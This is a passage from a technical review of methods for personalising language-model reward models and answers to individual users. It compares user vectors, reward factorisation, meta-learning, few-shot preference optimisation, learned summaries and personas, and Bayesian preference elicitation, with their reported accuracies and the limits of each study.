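| Pets | 60.7% | 75.3% | 100% |
| UltraFeedback, two types | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.7% |
| UltraFeedback, four types | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% |

The pooled model scored 62.6% on the two-type data, well above the 50% in Poddar and colleagues' experiments. The two papers evidently used different versions of the test, so the figures are comparable only within each paper.

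Swap-guided learning clearly prevents collapse and adds less than 2% to training time. But the gain on the two-type data is only about one point, and the reshaped distribution seems to matter more than the mirror-image loss. On the four-type data, with the loss alone, the vector still collapsed and accuracy was 57.2%. Accuracy was 59.1% with the reshaped distribution alone and 62.1% with both. The third change added almost nothing when the labels were clean, but when a quarter of the labels were flipped, it raised the smaller model's accuracy from 58.1% to 61.4%.

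The mirrored user is also an odd user to train on, because someone who reversed every choice would prefer honest answers to helpful ones but also garbled answers to clear ones.

### Adding up shared rewards

A neural encoder is one way to turn choices into a vector. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, give the vector a simpler role. Their method, PReF, assumes that everybody's reward is a weighted sum of the same few base rewards:

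r(x, y, u) = λ₁(u) · φ₁(x, y) + λ₂(u) · φ₂(x, y) + … + λ_J(u) · φ_J(x, y)

The φ terms are the same for all users and measure qualities of a response, such as length or formality. Each λ weight is how much user u likes or dislikes one of those qualities. Suppose the base reward for detail is 1 point higher for the detailed answer than for the short one. A "detailed" user from the earlier example would have a weight of about 2.2 on that reward, and a "short" user about −1.4.

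Shenfeld and colleagues learn the base rewards from the training data rather than specifying them in advance. They arrange the data as a table with a row for each user, a column for each pair of responses, and the user's choice in each cell. Singular value decomposition then finds a few patterns whose weighted sums best approximate the rows. They use these patterns to initialize a neural network, then train the base rewards and the weights together on the Bradley–Terry loss. Results varied much more between runs when training started from random values, because the weights and the base rewards are multiplied together and training can settle on many different poor solutions. Doubling a base reward and halving every user's weight on it leaves the predictions unchanged, so Shenfeld and colleagues also penalize large weights to control the scale.

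The table needs several users who have judged the same pair, because otherwise a difference in their choices might come from the users or from the pairs. Most datasets, including PRISM, lack this overlap, so Shenfeld and colleagues had language models play PRISM's participants and supply 50 judgements per pair. Their other dataset, Attributes, has 84 simulated users, each with two traits such as "concise" and "formal". They asked GPT-4 to describe the base rewards that PReF found in Attributes, and its labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness".

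For a new user, PReF keeps the base rewards fixed and estimates only the weights. Estimating them is ordinary logistic regression, which has a single best solution and takes very little computation. Its penalised form also works with only a few answers from the user.

PReF uses the user's earlier answers to choose each new question. It looks for the pair of responses whose predicted difference in reward is most uncertain, as measured by √(dᵀ H⁻¹ d). Here d lists the differences between the two responses on the base rewards, and H is a matrix that grows in the directions the user's answers have already provided information about. If a user has compared several pairs that differ in length but none that differ in formality, the next pair will differ in formality. PReF can also generate two responses that differ in the required way. With questions chosen this way, 15 answers worked as well as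 more than 40 answers to random questions.

In tests with simulated judges on PRISM, PReF's answers beat non-personalised ones 77% of the time after five choices and 80% after ten. Answers based on instructions participants had written for themselves won 62% of the time. This supports the idea that choices can reveal preferences that people don't put into words, although here a language model made the choices.

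Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer judged 30 pairs of responses. PReF used the first 15 to estimate the volunteer's weights. The other 15 compared GPT-4o's normal answer with a revision of it chosen to suit the volunteer. The revised answers won 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). Some volunteers almost always preferred them, while others were close to indifferent.

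The base rewards came entirely from simulated users, so it is encouraging that they worked for real people. But because nobody in the trial received revisions chosen for a different person, some of the 67% may reflect a general liking for the revised answers.

### Learning a starting point for new users

PReF's regression uses the shared base rewards, but training doesn't prepare the model for having only a few answers from each person. Meta Reward Modeling, by Cai and colleagues, trains for that situation directly. It also uses a weighted sum of base rewards, and it adds learned starting weights, w₀. The method adapts model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), a 2017 technique that looks for a starting point from which a model can learn a new task in one or a few steps.

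The inner step fits one user's weights. It begins at w₀ and moves a short way in the direction that most reduces the loss on the user's support set:

w_u = w₀ − α · (gradient of the loss on u's support set)

For a single comparison, this gives w_u = w₀ + α (1 − p) d, where p is the probability the model assigned to the user's choice and d is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's on each base reward. The weights therefore move further when p is low.

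In the running example, with a single base reward for detail and d equal to 1 for a detailed choice, the best starting weight is −0.66, which predicts that 34% of users will pick the detailed answer. If a new user picks it, one gradient step with α = 1.44 raises her weight to 0.29. The predicted chance that she will pick the detailed answer next time rises to 57%, the same as under Bayes' rule. If she picks the short answer instead, the step lowers that chance to 24%, close to the 22% from Bayes' rule. One gradient step can therefore come close to the right inference, provided the starting weight and step size suit the population.

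After the inner step adapts the weights to a training user, the outer step measures the loss on other choices by the same user, called the query set. It then adjusts the starting weights, w₀, and the base rewards to reduce that loss. This adjustment accounts for the inner step, so the method learns starting weights that predict well after adaptation, even if they predict less well before it. Cai and colleagues put 10% of each training user's data in the support set and 90% in the query set.

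They also give more influence to users whom the model still predicts badly after the inner step. In the outer step, each user's query loss L is multiplied by

σ((L − τ) / γ)

where τ is the median loss in the batch and γ is 0.5. If τ is 0.7, a user with a loss of 0.9 has a multiplier of 0.60 and a user with a loss of 0.5 has one of 0.40. Easy users still count, because training only on the hardest ones proved unstable. A high loss can mean that a user has unusual preferences, but it can also mean that the user chooses inconsistently, and extra attention to inconsistent users teaches the model little.

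Cai and colleagues tested the method on real people's choices from PRISM (1,287 users) and from a dataset of Reddit post summaries (40 annotators). They trained on half the users in each dataset and held out the other half. The table shows accuracy on new choices by both groups, with 100 comparisons for each training user in the Reddit data. LoRe also uses a weighted sum, but without the meta-learning.

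| Method | PRISM, users in training | PRISM, held-out users | Reddit, users in training | Reddit, held-out users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 64.3% | 64.2% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| VPL | 64.6% | 64.0% | 67.6% | 67.7% |
| LoRe | 63.0% | 63.1% | 68.1% | 68.6% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 64.8% | 64.9% | 68.7% | 69.0% |

Accuracy is as high for held-out users as for users in training, which is the aim of meta-learning. But it is only 0.5 to 1.2 points higher than the pooled model's. An off-the-shelf reward model scored 59.5% on PRISM, so pooled training on the dataset raised accuracy by nearly 5 points before any personalisation. With embeddings from a newer reward model, Meta Reward Modeling reached 65.2% on PRISM's held-out users and 69.6% on Reddit's. These are the results that Cai and colleagues mark as statistically significant, but the trained baselines used the older embeddings.

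Removing the meta-learning lowered accuracy on PRISM's held-out users from 64.9% to 63.1%, and removing the emphasis on hard users lowered it to 64.5%. That emphasis clearly did little for the worst-predicted tenth of those users, raising accuracy from 37.2% to 37.9%, which is still worse than guessing. Luck explains part of this low accuracy, since each person's score is based on about three conversations and the worst tenth will include people whose few choices happened to go against the model.

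The two weighted-sum methods benefited from different numbers of base rewards. PReF kept improving up to about six on its version of PRISM, while Meta Reward Modeling gained almost nothing beyond two. One possible reason is that PReF's labels came from simulated users, who may follow their descriptions more consistently than people follow their own tastes.

### Storing a vector for each known user

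The methods described so far compute a user's vector from evidence supplied at the time of use. In *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) instead learn a vector for each user ID during training. Their method, P-DPO, does not use a separate reward model. It places the vector before the prompt, like a few extra words, and trains the language model and all the vectors together.

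Each user's vector is the sum of a generic vector, which everyone shares, and a personal offset. The loss has two parts:

loss = α · DPO loss with the user's own vector + (1 − α) · DPO loss with the generic vector

Both parts use the same comparisons. The model learns what distinguishes this user from the first part, and how to respond to an unknown user from the second, which ignores the ID. Li and colleagues weight the two parts equally in their first two experiments. In another version, each user's vector is a mixture of 10 or 100 shared vectors. This leaves fewer values to learn and suits large groups of users with overlapping tastes. The model can also take a written description of the user as input, if there is one.

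In their first experiment, Li and colleagues took ten annotators from the Reddit data and relabelled the comparisons so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter one. The model learned to write longer summaries for the seven and empty ones for the other three, although the training data contained no empty summaries. Li and colleagues count this as a success because, according to the Bradley–Terry model, a user who always prefers the shorter text would like an empty one best. But a real person who likes short summaries still wants a summary, so personalised training can push a preference too far, just as pooled training can. Here, only one user's choices limited how far the model went.

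A second test used six simulated users with contrasting tastes in expertise, informativeness and style, with GPT-4 as the judge. P-DPO beat ordinary DPO about 91% of the time. It also won 70% of comparisons with a model that had not had this preference training but whose prompt described each user's tastes.

Li and colleagues compared P-DPO with ordinary DPO on PRISM, giving both the participants' descriptions of themselves. With GPT-4o judging in the role of the participants, P-DPO won 62% to 66% of 76 cases. Ties count as wins for both methods, so these figures overstate P-DPO's lead. The results also combine cases from ten users who were in the training data and ten who were not, so they don't show how much P-DPO helped the new users, for whom it had only the generic vector and their own descriptions.

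### What each method needs from a new user

| Method | What the new user supplies | What the system does | What training requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPL and swap-guided learning | Up to 8 comparisons in the language tests | Runs the encoder once | Several comparisons from each user |
| PReF | About 5 to 20 comparisons, chosen one at a time | Fits six to eight weights by logistic regression | Several users who judged the same pairs |
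| Meta Reward Modeling | About three conversations (PRISM) or up to 50 comparisons (Reddit) | Takes one gradient step on two weights | Enough choices from each user to split into support and query sets |
| P-DPO | Nothing, for the generic vector | Uses the generic vector | The user's own comparisons, for a personal vector |

P-DPO doesn't need any comparisons from a new user, but it also doesn't learn from the choices she makes. To give her a personal vector, developers would have to collect her comparisons and run more training, then repeat the process if her tastes changed. The other methods can update her vector whenever she makes another choice.

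Which of those methods works better may depend on how many choices the user is willing to make. Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with VPL on their simulated Attributes users. After five answers, PReF scored 77% and VPL 78%. After 20, PReF had reached 85%, while VPL had stopped improving at 80%. (The paper describes these figures as win rates in one place and as a measure of prediction accuracy in another.) Cai and colleagues saw a similar pattern in real people's choices, where LoRe lagged behind VPL when users supplied few examples and improved noticeably only when they supplied more. An encoder can draw on what it has learned about other users after one or two choices, but it has to compress everything into a vector in a single pass. A regression needs more answers at first but keeps improving as they accumulate. Meta Reward Modeling is meant to combine the two advantages by giving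 the regression a good starting point.

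## Training a model to adapt from examples and descriptions in its prompt

A user vector is compact, but people can't read it. Another approach is to put the user's choices, or a written summary of them, into the prompt as text. Training first teaches the model to use this kind of evidence, and the model then adapts to each user in context, with its weights fixed.

### Few-shot preference optimization

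The method that Singh and colleagues developed is called few-shot preference optimization (FSPO). Each training step goes like this:

1. Sample one user from the training data.
2. Sample four or eight of that user's comparisons and write them into the prompt, with both answers and the user's choice.
3. Add the question from another comparison by the same user.
4. Compute a preference loss on the two answers to that question.
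5. Update the weights, which all users share.

When the same user comes up again, the program draws a new sample of their comparisons, so the model can't rely on particular examples.

For the loss, Singh and colleagues mainly use IPO, a variant of DPO. Let S be the support set in the prompt, and suppose the user prefers A to B. The following quantity measures how far training has shifted the model towards A:

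h = log [π(A|S, x) / π_ref(A|S, x)] − log [π(B|S, x) / π_ref(B|S, x)]

The objective is then:

minimise: average over users, support sets and other comparisons of (h − 1/(2β))²

If β is 0.1, the target for h is 5, which corresponds to odds of A against B about 150 times those in the starting model. IPO also penalizes values of h above the target, whereas DPO would keep pushing h upwards. The starting model has already had one round of training to imitate the preferred answers with the support set in its prompt.

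Unlike pooled DPO, FSPO includes the user's other choices in each prompt, shown as S in these formulas. When a "short" user and a "detailed" user disagree about the same pair of answers, pooled DPO receives opposite labels for identical inputs. With S included, the inputs differ, so the model can learn to favour a different answer for each user.

A model without this training can also read examples in its prompt, but it has had little practice at applying someone's taste in one area to a question about another. In one illustration from Singh and colleagues, a user prefers a quiet birthday dinner and a film to a party on a yacht. When the user later asks for ideas for a new hobby, the trained model suggests photography, which people can explore at their own pace.

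*Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) had already applied this kind of training to opinion surveys. It left the language model unchanged and added a separate transformer, the type of neural network that language models are built from. This module takes embeddings of survey questions and answers, along with the share of a group that chose each answer, and predicts the shares for other questions. Each training step samples a group and randomly splits its questions into examples given to the module and questions whose shares it must predict. The order of the examples is guaranteed not to affect the predictions, which isn't true of FSPO. On average, the module beat the best alternative by 7.1% for 22 US demographic groups and by 8.4% for 14 countries. But it only scores answers, so developers need a further step to make a model write them, and multiple-choice surveys are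 a much simpler test than open-ended questions.

### Writing a description of the user first

FSPO has an optional extra step, in which the model writes a description of the user before it answers. Singh and colleagues simulate their training users, so each user has a true description. The model writes several descriptions based on the user's choices, and the researchers treat the one closest in meaning to the true description as the preferred response. They then train on the resulting preference pairs with the same loss as before. To answer a question, the model reads the user's choices, its own description and the question.

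Language models already follow written instructions well, and a description works much like an instruction. The system can also store the description and reuse it for later questions.

The model's description of a user can miss a lot. In one published example, the simulated user is a 53-year-old travel writer in North America who likes spontaneous adventures and values financial security. The model described somebody who cares about nature, human connection and environmental sustainability more than material wealth. This partly fits her full description, which mentions well-being and responsible choices. But her full description doesn't mention a commitment to the environment, and the model left out her travel writing. When she asked about volunteering, the model suggested community gardens and nature reserves.

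### Making over a million synthetic preferences

Collecting many choices from each of thousands of people is expensive, so Singh and colleagues generated theirs with language models. The three datasets contain about 1.38 million examples in total:

- **Reviews:** users want reviews of films, programmes and books that are positive or negative, and concise or long.
- **Explanations:** users differ in education. The easy version has five levels, from primary school to expert, and the hard version has 550 users whose expertise varies by subject.
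- **General questions:** 1,500 users with detailed descriptions choose between answers to questions such as what to do at the weekend.

The approach comes from robotics, where engineers train robots in many different simulations so that the real world will resemble something the robot has already encountered. Here, each simulated user is one of the variations.

The answers had to be diverse, because a choice between two nearly identical answers reveals nothing about the person choosing. Raising the randomness of a single model's output barely helped. Ten answers from Llama 3.2 3B to the same question had an average similarity of 0.94, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. For the general questions, the researchers asked a model to list different viewpoints first, such as visiting museums or going on a hike, and then write an answer from each. Doing this with several models lowered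 the average similarity to 0.71.

The choices also had to be consistent. If a description doesn't mention diet, the model playing the user may choose a vegan cake recipe in one comparison and a steakhouse in another. No stable preference explains both choices, so neither helps to predict the next one. When a description didn't settle a choice, Singh and colleagues had a model pick an answer at random and add a fact to the description that would lead to the same choice in future. They also presented each pair in both orders and discarded it if the choice changed. The random picks also help by giving users traits that a model might not associate with their age, gender or region.

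To test the effect, the researchers had GPT-4o make the same choices repeatedly. Entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its choices were, fell from 0.64 to 0.13 after the descriptions were filled in. An entropy of 0.64 corresponds to giving the more common answer about 67% of the time, and 0.13 corresponds to about 97%. Real people are unlikely to be that consistent. These figures describe the data and don't show how much diversity or consistency contributed to the trained model's success with real people.

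### Results with simulated users and real people

Across the three datasets, FSPO's answers beat those of the base model, Llama 3.2 3B, 87% of the time on average. GPT-4o judged each pair of answers and was given the simulated user's description. The table shows win rates against the base model on the general questions, with users and questions that were both new to the trained models.

| Method | Win rate |
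|---|---|
| Eight examples in the prompt, no training | 63.2% |
| VPL | 67.3% |
| Pooled IPO | 72.4% |
| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO with a description | 90.3% |
| Base model given the user's true description | 90.9% |

Pooled IPO, which uses no information about the individual user, achieved more than two-thirds of FSPO's lead over an even 50%. FSPO's win rate rose from 65.7% with one example to 72.1% with four and 82.6% with eight, so it needed more than four choices from a user to do better than pooled training.

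The near-perfect result with a description is partly due to how the test works. The judge decides by reading the user's description, whereas a real person's preferences don't come from a paragraph of text. A model that can reconstruct the description therefore has most of the information it needs.

For the test with real people, Singh and colleagues recruited their 50 participants through Prolific, a website for finding research volunteers, and split them evenly across genders and continents. Each person chose between two responses to each of 20 questions, based on which they preferred and found more helpful. The first nine choices went into the model's prompt. For the other 11 questions, one response came from FSPO and the other from a baseline, in random order. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers matched these responses for length (about 250 words), formatting and the number of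 different suggestions.

FSPO won 68% of comparisons with the base model and 72% with a model fine-tuned on answers from the synthetic dataset, about 70% overall. A result this far above 50% is unlikely to be luck, but each person made 11 judgements, and the significance test treats them all as independent.

It is less clear how much of the 70% comes from adapting to the individual. The human study did not include a pooled IPO model, which had beaten the base model 72% of the time with simulated users. As in PReF's trial, it also did not show anyone answers meant for a different person. Part of the 70% may therefore come from the general effects of preference training on answers.

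Singh and colleagues report that FSPO predicted 82.8% of real people's choices on PRISM, compared with 61.7% for pooled IPO. Other methods mostly score between 55% and 68% on PRISM. They describe the test in only a few sentences, so the result is weak evidence of how FSPO compares with the alternatives until someone reproduces it.

### Training a summary by what it predicts

FSPO can train its descriptions against a correct answer only because its users are simulated. *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) judges a summary by whether it helps predict what the user will choose, a standard that also works for real people.

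The PLUS method trains two models together. A summariser turns a user's past conversations into a short summary z. A reward model then takes z as input, along with the prompt and each response. Training adjusts both models to reduce the usual Bradley–Terry loss on the user's choices.

The reward model can learn from this loss directly, but the summariser can't, because a summary's usefulness can be measured only once it is complete and the reward model has processed it. Nam and colleagues therefore train the summariser by reinforcement learning and score each summary by the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gives to the user's actual choice. A summary that leads to a probability of 90% scores −0.11, while one that leads to 50%, no better than guessing, scores −0.69. Training alternates between the two models, so each adjusts to changes in the other.

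The next table shows how often reward models with 0.5 billion parameters correctly predicted users' choices. For the Pets column, the models trained on people's choices between dogs and cats, then predicted choices between birds and rabbits.

| What the reward model reads | UltraFeedback, two types | UltraFeedback, four types | Pets, new animals | PRISM, known users | PRISM, new users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
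| Nothing about the user (pooled) | 58.1% | 53.5% | 49.5% | 59.8% | 62.9% |
| User vector (VPL) | 58.4% | 54.2% | 44.8% | 60.4% | 59.1% |
| Raw examples | 59.6% | 57.2% | 72.5% | 60.1% | 60.6% |
| Summary, summariser not trained | 59.9% | 56.9% | 85.8% | 61.3% | 62.3% |
| PLUS | 69.4% | 62.1% | 93.7% | 62.9% | 59.7% |

PLUS clearly did best with the artificial users, including those who cared about new animals. Training both the summariser and the reward model mattered more than using a stronger summariser. With summaries by GPT-4o, a much stronger model, a larger reward model reached only 59.3% on the two-type data. PLUS also worked almost as well (68.3%) when the summariser was given only the answers users had chosen. This is useful because people rarely see two answers to the same question.

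With real people, PLUS's gains were small for users seen in training. On PRISM participants absent from training, it was three points less accurate than the pooled model and also less accurate than its own untrained version. The summariser may have overfitted to the 1,000 people it was trained on.

Nam and colleagues also gave the summaries to GPT-4o, which then answered new questions from 308 held-out PRISM participants. A reward model that uses participants' own ratings of what matters to them scored these answers above GPT-4o's normal ones 72% of the time. That model predicts new participants' real choices only 62% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that they would have preferred the personalised answers. A test on real choices was less favourable. The summaries raised GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting new users' choices from 66% to 72%, but the newer GPT-4.1 stayed at 74%.

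A readable summary lets users see what the system has learned about them from past conversations. PLUS wrote that one cat lover wanted information about cats and not dogs. The untrained summariser wrote that a user in the same dataset "prefers short, factual information", which had nothing to do with the choice between cats and dogs. Anyone reading that summary could spot the mistake. Nam and colleagues suggest letting users edit their summaries, though they did not test this.

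A user who reads a summary may still not know how the reward model will apply it. The reward model trains together with the model that writes the summaries, so a phrase could take on a meaning for the reward model that a person wouldn't see. GPT-4o also improves when given the same summaries, which suggests that they mostly keep their ordinary meaning. Many summaries are also vague. Several published PRISM summaries mention detailed explanations and balanced perspectives, which would suit a large share of users.

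### Personas and scoring criteria

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) builds a prompt for each user without changing any model's weights. A language model guesses which answer the user chose in a past comparison and explains why. SynthesizeMe discards the explanations behind wrong guesses. It repeats this with ten random samples of the user's comparisons and keeps the explanations that best help the model predict choices it has set aside. The language model turns these explanations into a persona, a short description of the user. It then goes through the comparisons again, using the persona, to find the most informative examples. The finished prompt contains the persona and those examples.

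Checking the explanations against other choices is important, because a guess has a 50% chance of being right whatever the reason behind it. But users typically supply only 5 to 15 comparisons, so there are few choices to check against.

Ryan and colleagues checked the personas against the sentence or two that PRISM's participants had written about what they wanted from an AI system. GPT-4o-mini judged that personas from Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model they used, strongly matched the right participant's statement 56% of the time and a randomly chosen participant's statement 46% to 47% of the time. The personas therefore contain some real information about the individual, but also a lot that would fit almost anybody.

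A fixed persona also can't account for someone who wants brief answers while driving and long ones in a relaxed chat. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead have the reward model write a new persona for each question, then a weighted list of scoring criteria, and score each response against those criteria. The criteria might include factual accuracy and structure for one question, and openness and depth for another.

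The model learns this in three stages. It first imitates examples written by OpenAI's o3, which the researchers filtered for quality. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewards it for scoring the user's chosen response higher and for writing criteria that cover the user's stated preferences. The model sees only the user's past choices at this stage, so it has to infer those preferences. The last stage gradually adds harder comparisons.

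P-GenRM can also borrow from similar users, as a shopping website does when it recommends what customers with similar tastes have bought. The system sorts the written preference descriptions into 50 clusters, finds the cluster closest to the current user and selects the most similar people in it. The final score of a response adds two averages:

score = average of m scores based on this user's preferences + average of n scores based on similar users' preferences

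Zhang and colleagues tested different values of m and n on the benchmark that Ryan and colleagues assembled from PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models' answers. These are the results with an 8-billion-parameter model:

| Scores based on this user (m) | Scores based on similar users (n) | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| 16 | 0 | 73.9% | 66.7% |
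| 32 | 0 | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| 16 | 8 | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| 16 | 16 | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| 0 | 8 | 66.9% | 57.7% |

Adding eight similar users to 16 personal scores improved results by one or two points, about as much as generating 16 more personal scores. Adding 16 similar users made results worse than using a single personal score, presumably because the extra people were less similar. Using only similar users gave even worse results.

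Even without borrowing, P-GenRM beat a pooled reward model of the same size, which scored 67.2% on Chatbot Arena and 63.3% on PRISM. Some of this lead may come from P-GenRM writing out its reasoning before scoring, which could help even if it had no information about the user.

The evidence on people with short histories is weaker. Zhang and colleagues had P-GenRM rank six language models' answers to personal questions, then compared its rankings with a reference ranking produced by three other models. The average correlation across three topics was 0.638, compared with 0.619 for the far larger Qwen3 235B. With six items to rank, a correlation can change only in steps of about 0.057. P-GenRM was one step ahead of Qwen3 on two topics and one step behind on the third.

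### Choosing between examples and summaries

Summaries lose detail, and for real people the loss can outweigh the benefits. Ryan and colleagues tested the parts of their prompt separately, with Llama 3.3 70B predicting users' choices:

| What the prompt contains | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Persona only | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Selected examples only | 62.0% | 57.8% |
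| Persona and selected examples | 62.0% | 57.0% |

Examples alone raised accuracy by three to five points, while personas alone gave no useful improvement. Ryan and colleagues think that examples preserve nuances that personas leave out. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and a better prompt for writing personas, examples and personas together scored 61.6% on Chatbot Arena, compared with 55.1% for examples alone. Personas may therefore help more when a model is less able to interpret the examples itself.

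In Nam and colleagues' results on UltraFeedback, PLUS beat raw examples by ten points on the two-type data, which seems to suggest the opposite. But each of those users followed a rule that can be stated completely in one sentence, and few people's tastes are that simple.

Summaries have a clearer advantage when the subject changes. A model given raw comparisons about dogs and cats may learn to respond to the text about those animals instead of working out what the user likes. This would explain why raw examples did much worse than summaries when the animals changed.

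Examples also make the prompt longer. If each answer is 250 words long, eight comparisons between two answers add about 4,000 words to every prompt, while a summary may need only two or three sentences. Singh and colleagues point out that models can now read very long prompts, which makes this less of an obstacle, but longer prompts still take more computation.

The main risk of a summary is that it can state things that were never true. *RLPF* (2024), which also trains a summariser by how well its summaries predict users' behaviour, found that before training, summaries of people's viewing histories sometimes mentioned popular films they had never watched, such as *The Godfather*. Training made these errors less common but didn't eliminate them. A list of past choices can mislead a model, but it contains only choices the user made. A system that keeps this list can use it to check or rewrite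 a doubtful summary. If it keeps only the summary, it has to rely on the user to notice errors.

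## Learning what a user values during the conversation

The methods described so far mostly start from choices that a developer collected and labelled beforehand. In ordinary use, people ask for something, react to the answer and ask again. To adapt to them, an assistant has to update its estimate of the user's values as the conversation goes on, and it may have to ask about things the user wouldn't volunteer. Researchers have trained models to do both, though usually in separate experiments.

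### Updating from one choice to the next

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) studied how models update their estimates of a user's preferences, using a flight-booking task simple enough to calculate the ideal answer. In each of five rounds, the assistant sees three flights, described by departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and recommends one. It then learns which flight the user wanted. Every simulated user has a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of the four features and picks the flight with the highest weighted sum. Leaving out the user who is indifferent to all four features, there are 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users.

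A program called the Bayesian Assistant is the ideal. It starts by treating all 624 possible users as equally likely. After each choice it rules out those who would have chosen differently, then recommends the flight that best suits the average of the rest. If a user turns down a 14-hour flight for $190 and takes an eight-hour one for $1,000, both without stops, the program rules out anyone who cares only about saving money. But the user might want a short flight, a late departure or even an expensive ticket, and only later choices can distinguish these. After five rounds the program picks the user's flight about 80% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

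Qiu and colleagues gave the same task to eight language models, including GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All did considerably worse than the program, and most barely improved after the first round. Performance didn't meaningfully change when the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, described the flights in numbers, or extended the conversation to 30 rounds. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, untrained models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. The 720 people who played the assistant improved over the rounds, but they also fell well short of the program. None of the eight models was a reasoning model of the kind now standard, so current assistants may update better.

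### Teaching with educated guesses

The researchers then fine-tuned three models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on 6,240 simulated conversations, ten for each user. They compared two teachers, whose recommendations the models learned to reproduce. The "oracle" had access to the user's preferences and always recommended the right flight. The Bayesian Assistant had access only to the user's choices so far, so it was often wrong in the early rounds.

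Both kinds of training helped substantially, and the trained models kept improving from round to round. Training on the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations worked consistently better than training on the oracle's, even though the Bayesian Assistant makes mistakes. One likely reason is that the oracle's first recommendation depends on preferences the conversation hasn't yet revealed, so it is partly random from the model's perspective, while the Bayesian Assistant's guess depends only on evidence the model also has. Randomness doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because more examples should then have helped, and Qiu and colleagues saw no significant improvement when they added some. The result matters for methods such as FSPO and Meta Reward Modeling because they train on users' actual choices, which is equivalent to learning from the oracle.

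The skill carried over to other tasks. Models trained on flights with four features also improved on flights with between two and eight, and on hotels described by distance, price, rating and amenities. They also did much better than untrained models at recommending real products from a shopping website, where a user might want a machine-washable shirt in size XL. It would be hard to write a Bayesian Assistant for that task because the possible preferences are numerous and hard to list. Where shopping conversations were available for training, training directly on them still worked better.

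Qiu and colleagues asked 500 real people to rate how much each flight feature mattered to them and then to choose from five sets of flights. The untrained models predicted choices well from the first round because most people want cheap flights, but they learned nothing further about the individual. The trained models improved with each round but overtook the untrained ones only in some model families. Accuracy was much lower than with simulated users because participants' choices often contradicted their stated preferences.

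The Bayesian-taught models also did better with these participants than the Bayesian Assistant that taught them. The Bayesian Assistant is ideal only for users who behave as it assumes. It assumes that they never make a mistake, so one careless click can permanently rule out a person's true preferences. In the running example, by contrast, a "detailed" user picks the short answer 10% of the time, so one such choice only lowers the probability that she is "detailed".

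### What a model believes and what it does with the belief

A wrong recommendation can come from a wrong belief about the user or from failing to act on a correct one. Qiu and colleagues found signs of the second problem in the untrained models. They had the models rate the user's preference for each feature on a five-point scale (for price, from strongly wanting cheap flights to strongly wanting expensive ones), then calculated the best flight from those ratings. The calculated recommendations were generally more accurate than the models' direct recommendations, and the two agreed less than half the time.

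*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, including Qiu, 2026) looked for the same gap inside the trained models. It separated the belief about the user's weights, the choice rule that turns this belief into a probability for each flight, and the flight the model recommends. Different beliefs can lead to the same recommendation, so good recommendations don't prove that the belief behind them is sound.

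To read a model's belief, the researchers trained linear probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity. To find out whether the model used the belief, they blended in the average activity from conversations with, say, users who strongly wanted low prices, and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and stayed the same when it should not. They also passed the decoded belief to a program that calculated the best flight from it. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B:

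| Measure | Bayesian teacher | Oracle teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that match the Bayesian Assistant's | 84% | 69% |
| Correlation between the model's uncertainty and the Bayesian Assistant's | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Error in the decoded belief (KL divergence, best layer) | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Correct response to an inserted belief | 77% | 52% |
| Matching recommendations when a program acts on the decoded belief | 86% | 78% |

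In the last row, the program scored only two points higher than the Bayesian-taught model's own recommendations, so that model was already making nearly full use of its belief. The oracle-taught model had a poorer belief and also failed to use part of it, since the program gained nine points over its recommendations. Inserting the Bayesian-taught model's belief into the oracle-taught model raised its score on the fourth measure from 52% to 61%, still well below 77%.

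The evidence that the models use their beliefs is weaker than the evidence that they hold them. Changing the activity at a single word and layer had no effect, so Tsvilodub and colleagues had to change it at 33 tokens (words or parts of words) in a row, across eight layers. They chose those layers to suit the Bayesian-taught model, which may have disadvantaged the other model. A linear probe can also miss information that a more complicated one would find.

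The trained models were also overconfident. The Bayesian-taught model gave its chosen flight an average probability of 74%, while the Bayesian Assistant gave its own choice 46%. An assistant that used such probabilities to decide whether it had enough information about a user would stop asking questions too early.

### Choosing the next question

In the flight task, the assistant has no control over which flights come up. In a conversation it can ask, and some questions reveal more than others. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed a way to compare them in the 1950s, which Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, applied to conversations with a language model. It scores a question q by its expected information gain:

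EIG(q) = H(θ) − average, over the possible answers y, of H(θ | y, q)

θ stands for the user's preferences and H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. Entropy is 0 when the assistant is certain and 1 when it considers two possibilities equally likely. The average weights each answer by how likely the assistant thinks it is.

In the running example, the probability that a new user is "detailed" is 20%, which has an entropy of 0.72 bits. Showing her a short and a detailed answer leads to one of two results:

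| Her choice | Probability of this choice | Probability that she is "detailed" afterwards | Entropy afterwards |
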